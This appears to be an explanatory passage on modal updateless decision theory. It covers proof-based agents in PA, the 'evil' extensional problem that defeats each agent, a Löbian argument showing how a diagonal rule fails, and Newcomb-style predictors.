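A problem is extensional if the payoff depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Every agent of this kind has an extensional problem that defeats it, which writers on the subject call its "evil" problem. The evil problem for an agent *T* contains a calculation of what *T* does when it faces this very problem, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that the calculation has a definite result. A player who chooses as *T* does gets the second prize, and a player who chooses differently gets the first. *T* itself therefore gets the second prize, while a program that takes the other option without any reasoning gets the first.

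This is less damaging than it looks, because if *T* had chosen differently, the calculation would also have had a different result, so none of *T*'s options would have brought the first prize. *T* can also improve by using a stronger system. For every provably extensional problem, we can add finitely many true axioms to PA so that an agent searching from the best outcome down gets the best payoff available to any agent. The simplest axioms to add state each option's payoff. The strengthened agent is no longer the agent in the calculation, although it has an evil problem of its own.

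The result does not cover problems that mention the agent inside □. Suppose option 2 pays $5, and option 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take option 1, in which case it pays nothing. A program that always takes option 1 gets $10 if PA is sound, because PA then does not prove that the program does otherwise. The agent with the diagonal rule gets only $5. Let *C* be the sentence "if the agent takes option 1, it gets nothing".

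1. Suppose that *C* is provable.
2. Unless the diagonal rule applies, the agent compares nothing with $5 and takes option 2.
3. So if the agent takes option 1, it does so because of the diagonal rule, which means that PA proves that it does not take option 1.
4. In that case option 1 pays nothing, so *C* is true.
5. PA can follow lines 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves *C*.
6. The diagonal rule does not apply, because PA is sound. The agent therefore takes option 2.

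Here the nonstandard model gives the wrong answer. In every model where the agent takes option 1, it does so because of a "proof" of nonstandard length, which also triggers the penalty. In reality there is no such proof, and taking option 1 would presumably have brought $10. The agent has no sign of the error, because PA proves exactly one payoff for each option, as in the five-line Newcomb world. Using a stronger system does not solve the problem in general, since we can restate the problem with that system in place of PA.

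One could avoid the error by asking what outcome a stand-in that always takes option 1 would get. *on notation for modal udt* explains why the agents in this framework cannot do this. Barasz and colleagues' programs receive the opponent's source code, so they can work out what the opponent would do against a third program. The agents here receive only a world that already contains them, with no marked place for a substitute. According to the post, the framework is meant to capture this limitation, because a real agent is also an ordinary part of its world, with no such place marked.

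For some pairs of problems, no agent of this form succeeds in both. In one such pair, the good outcome occurs in the first world exactly if PA proves that the agent does *a*, and in the second exactly if PA proves that the agent does not do *a*. A program that always does *a* succeeds in the first, and a program that never does *a* succeeds in the second. But if a single rule succeeded in both, PA would prove in each world that the good outcome occurs. Since the rule depends only on what PA proves about the outcome, it would then prescribe the same act in both worlds and fail in one of them.

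A Newcomb predictor that searches for proofs belongs to the same family. The agent's act alone does not determine the payoff, because under *M* ↔ □*A*, taking one box pays $1,000,000 if PA proves that the agent does so, and nothing if the agent takes one box but PA does not prove it.
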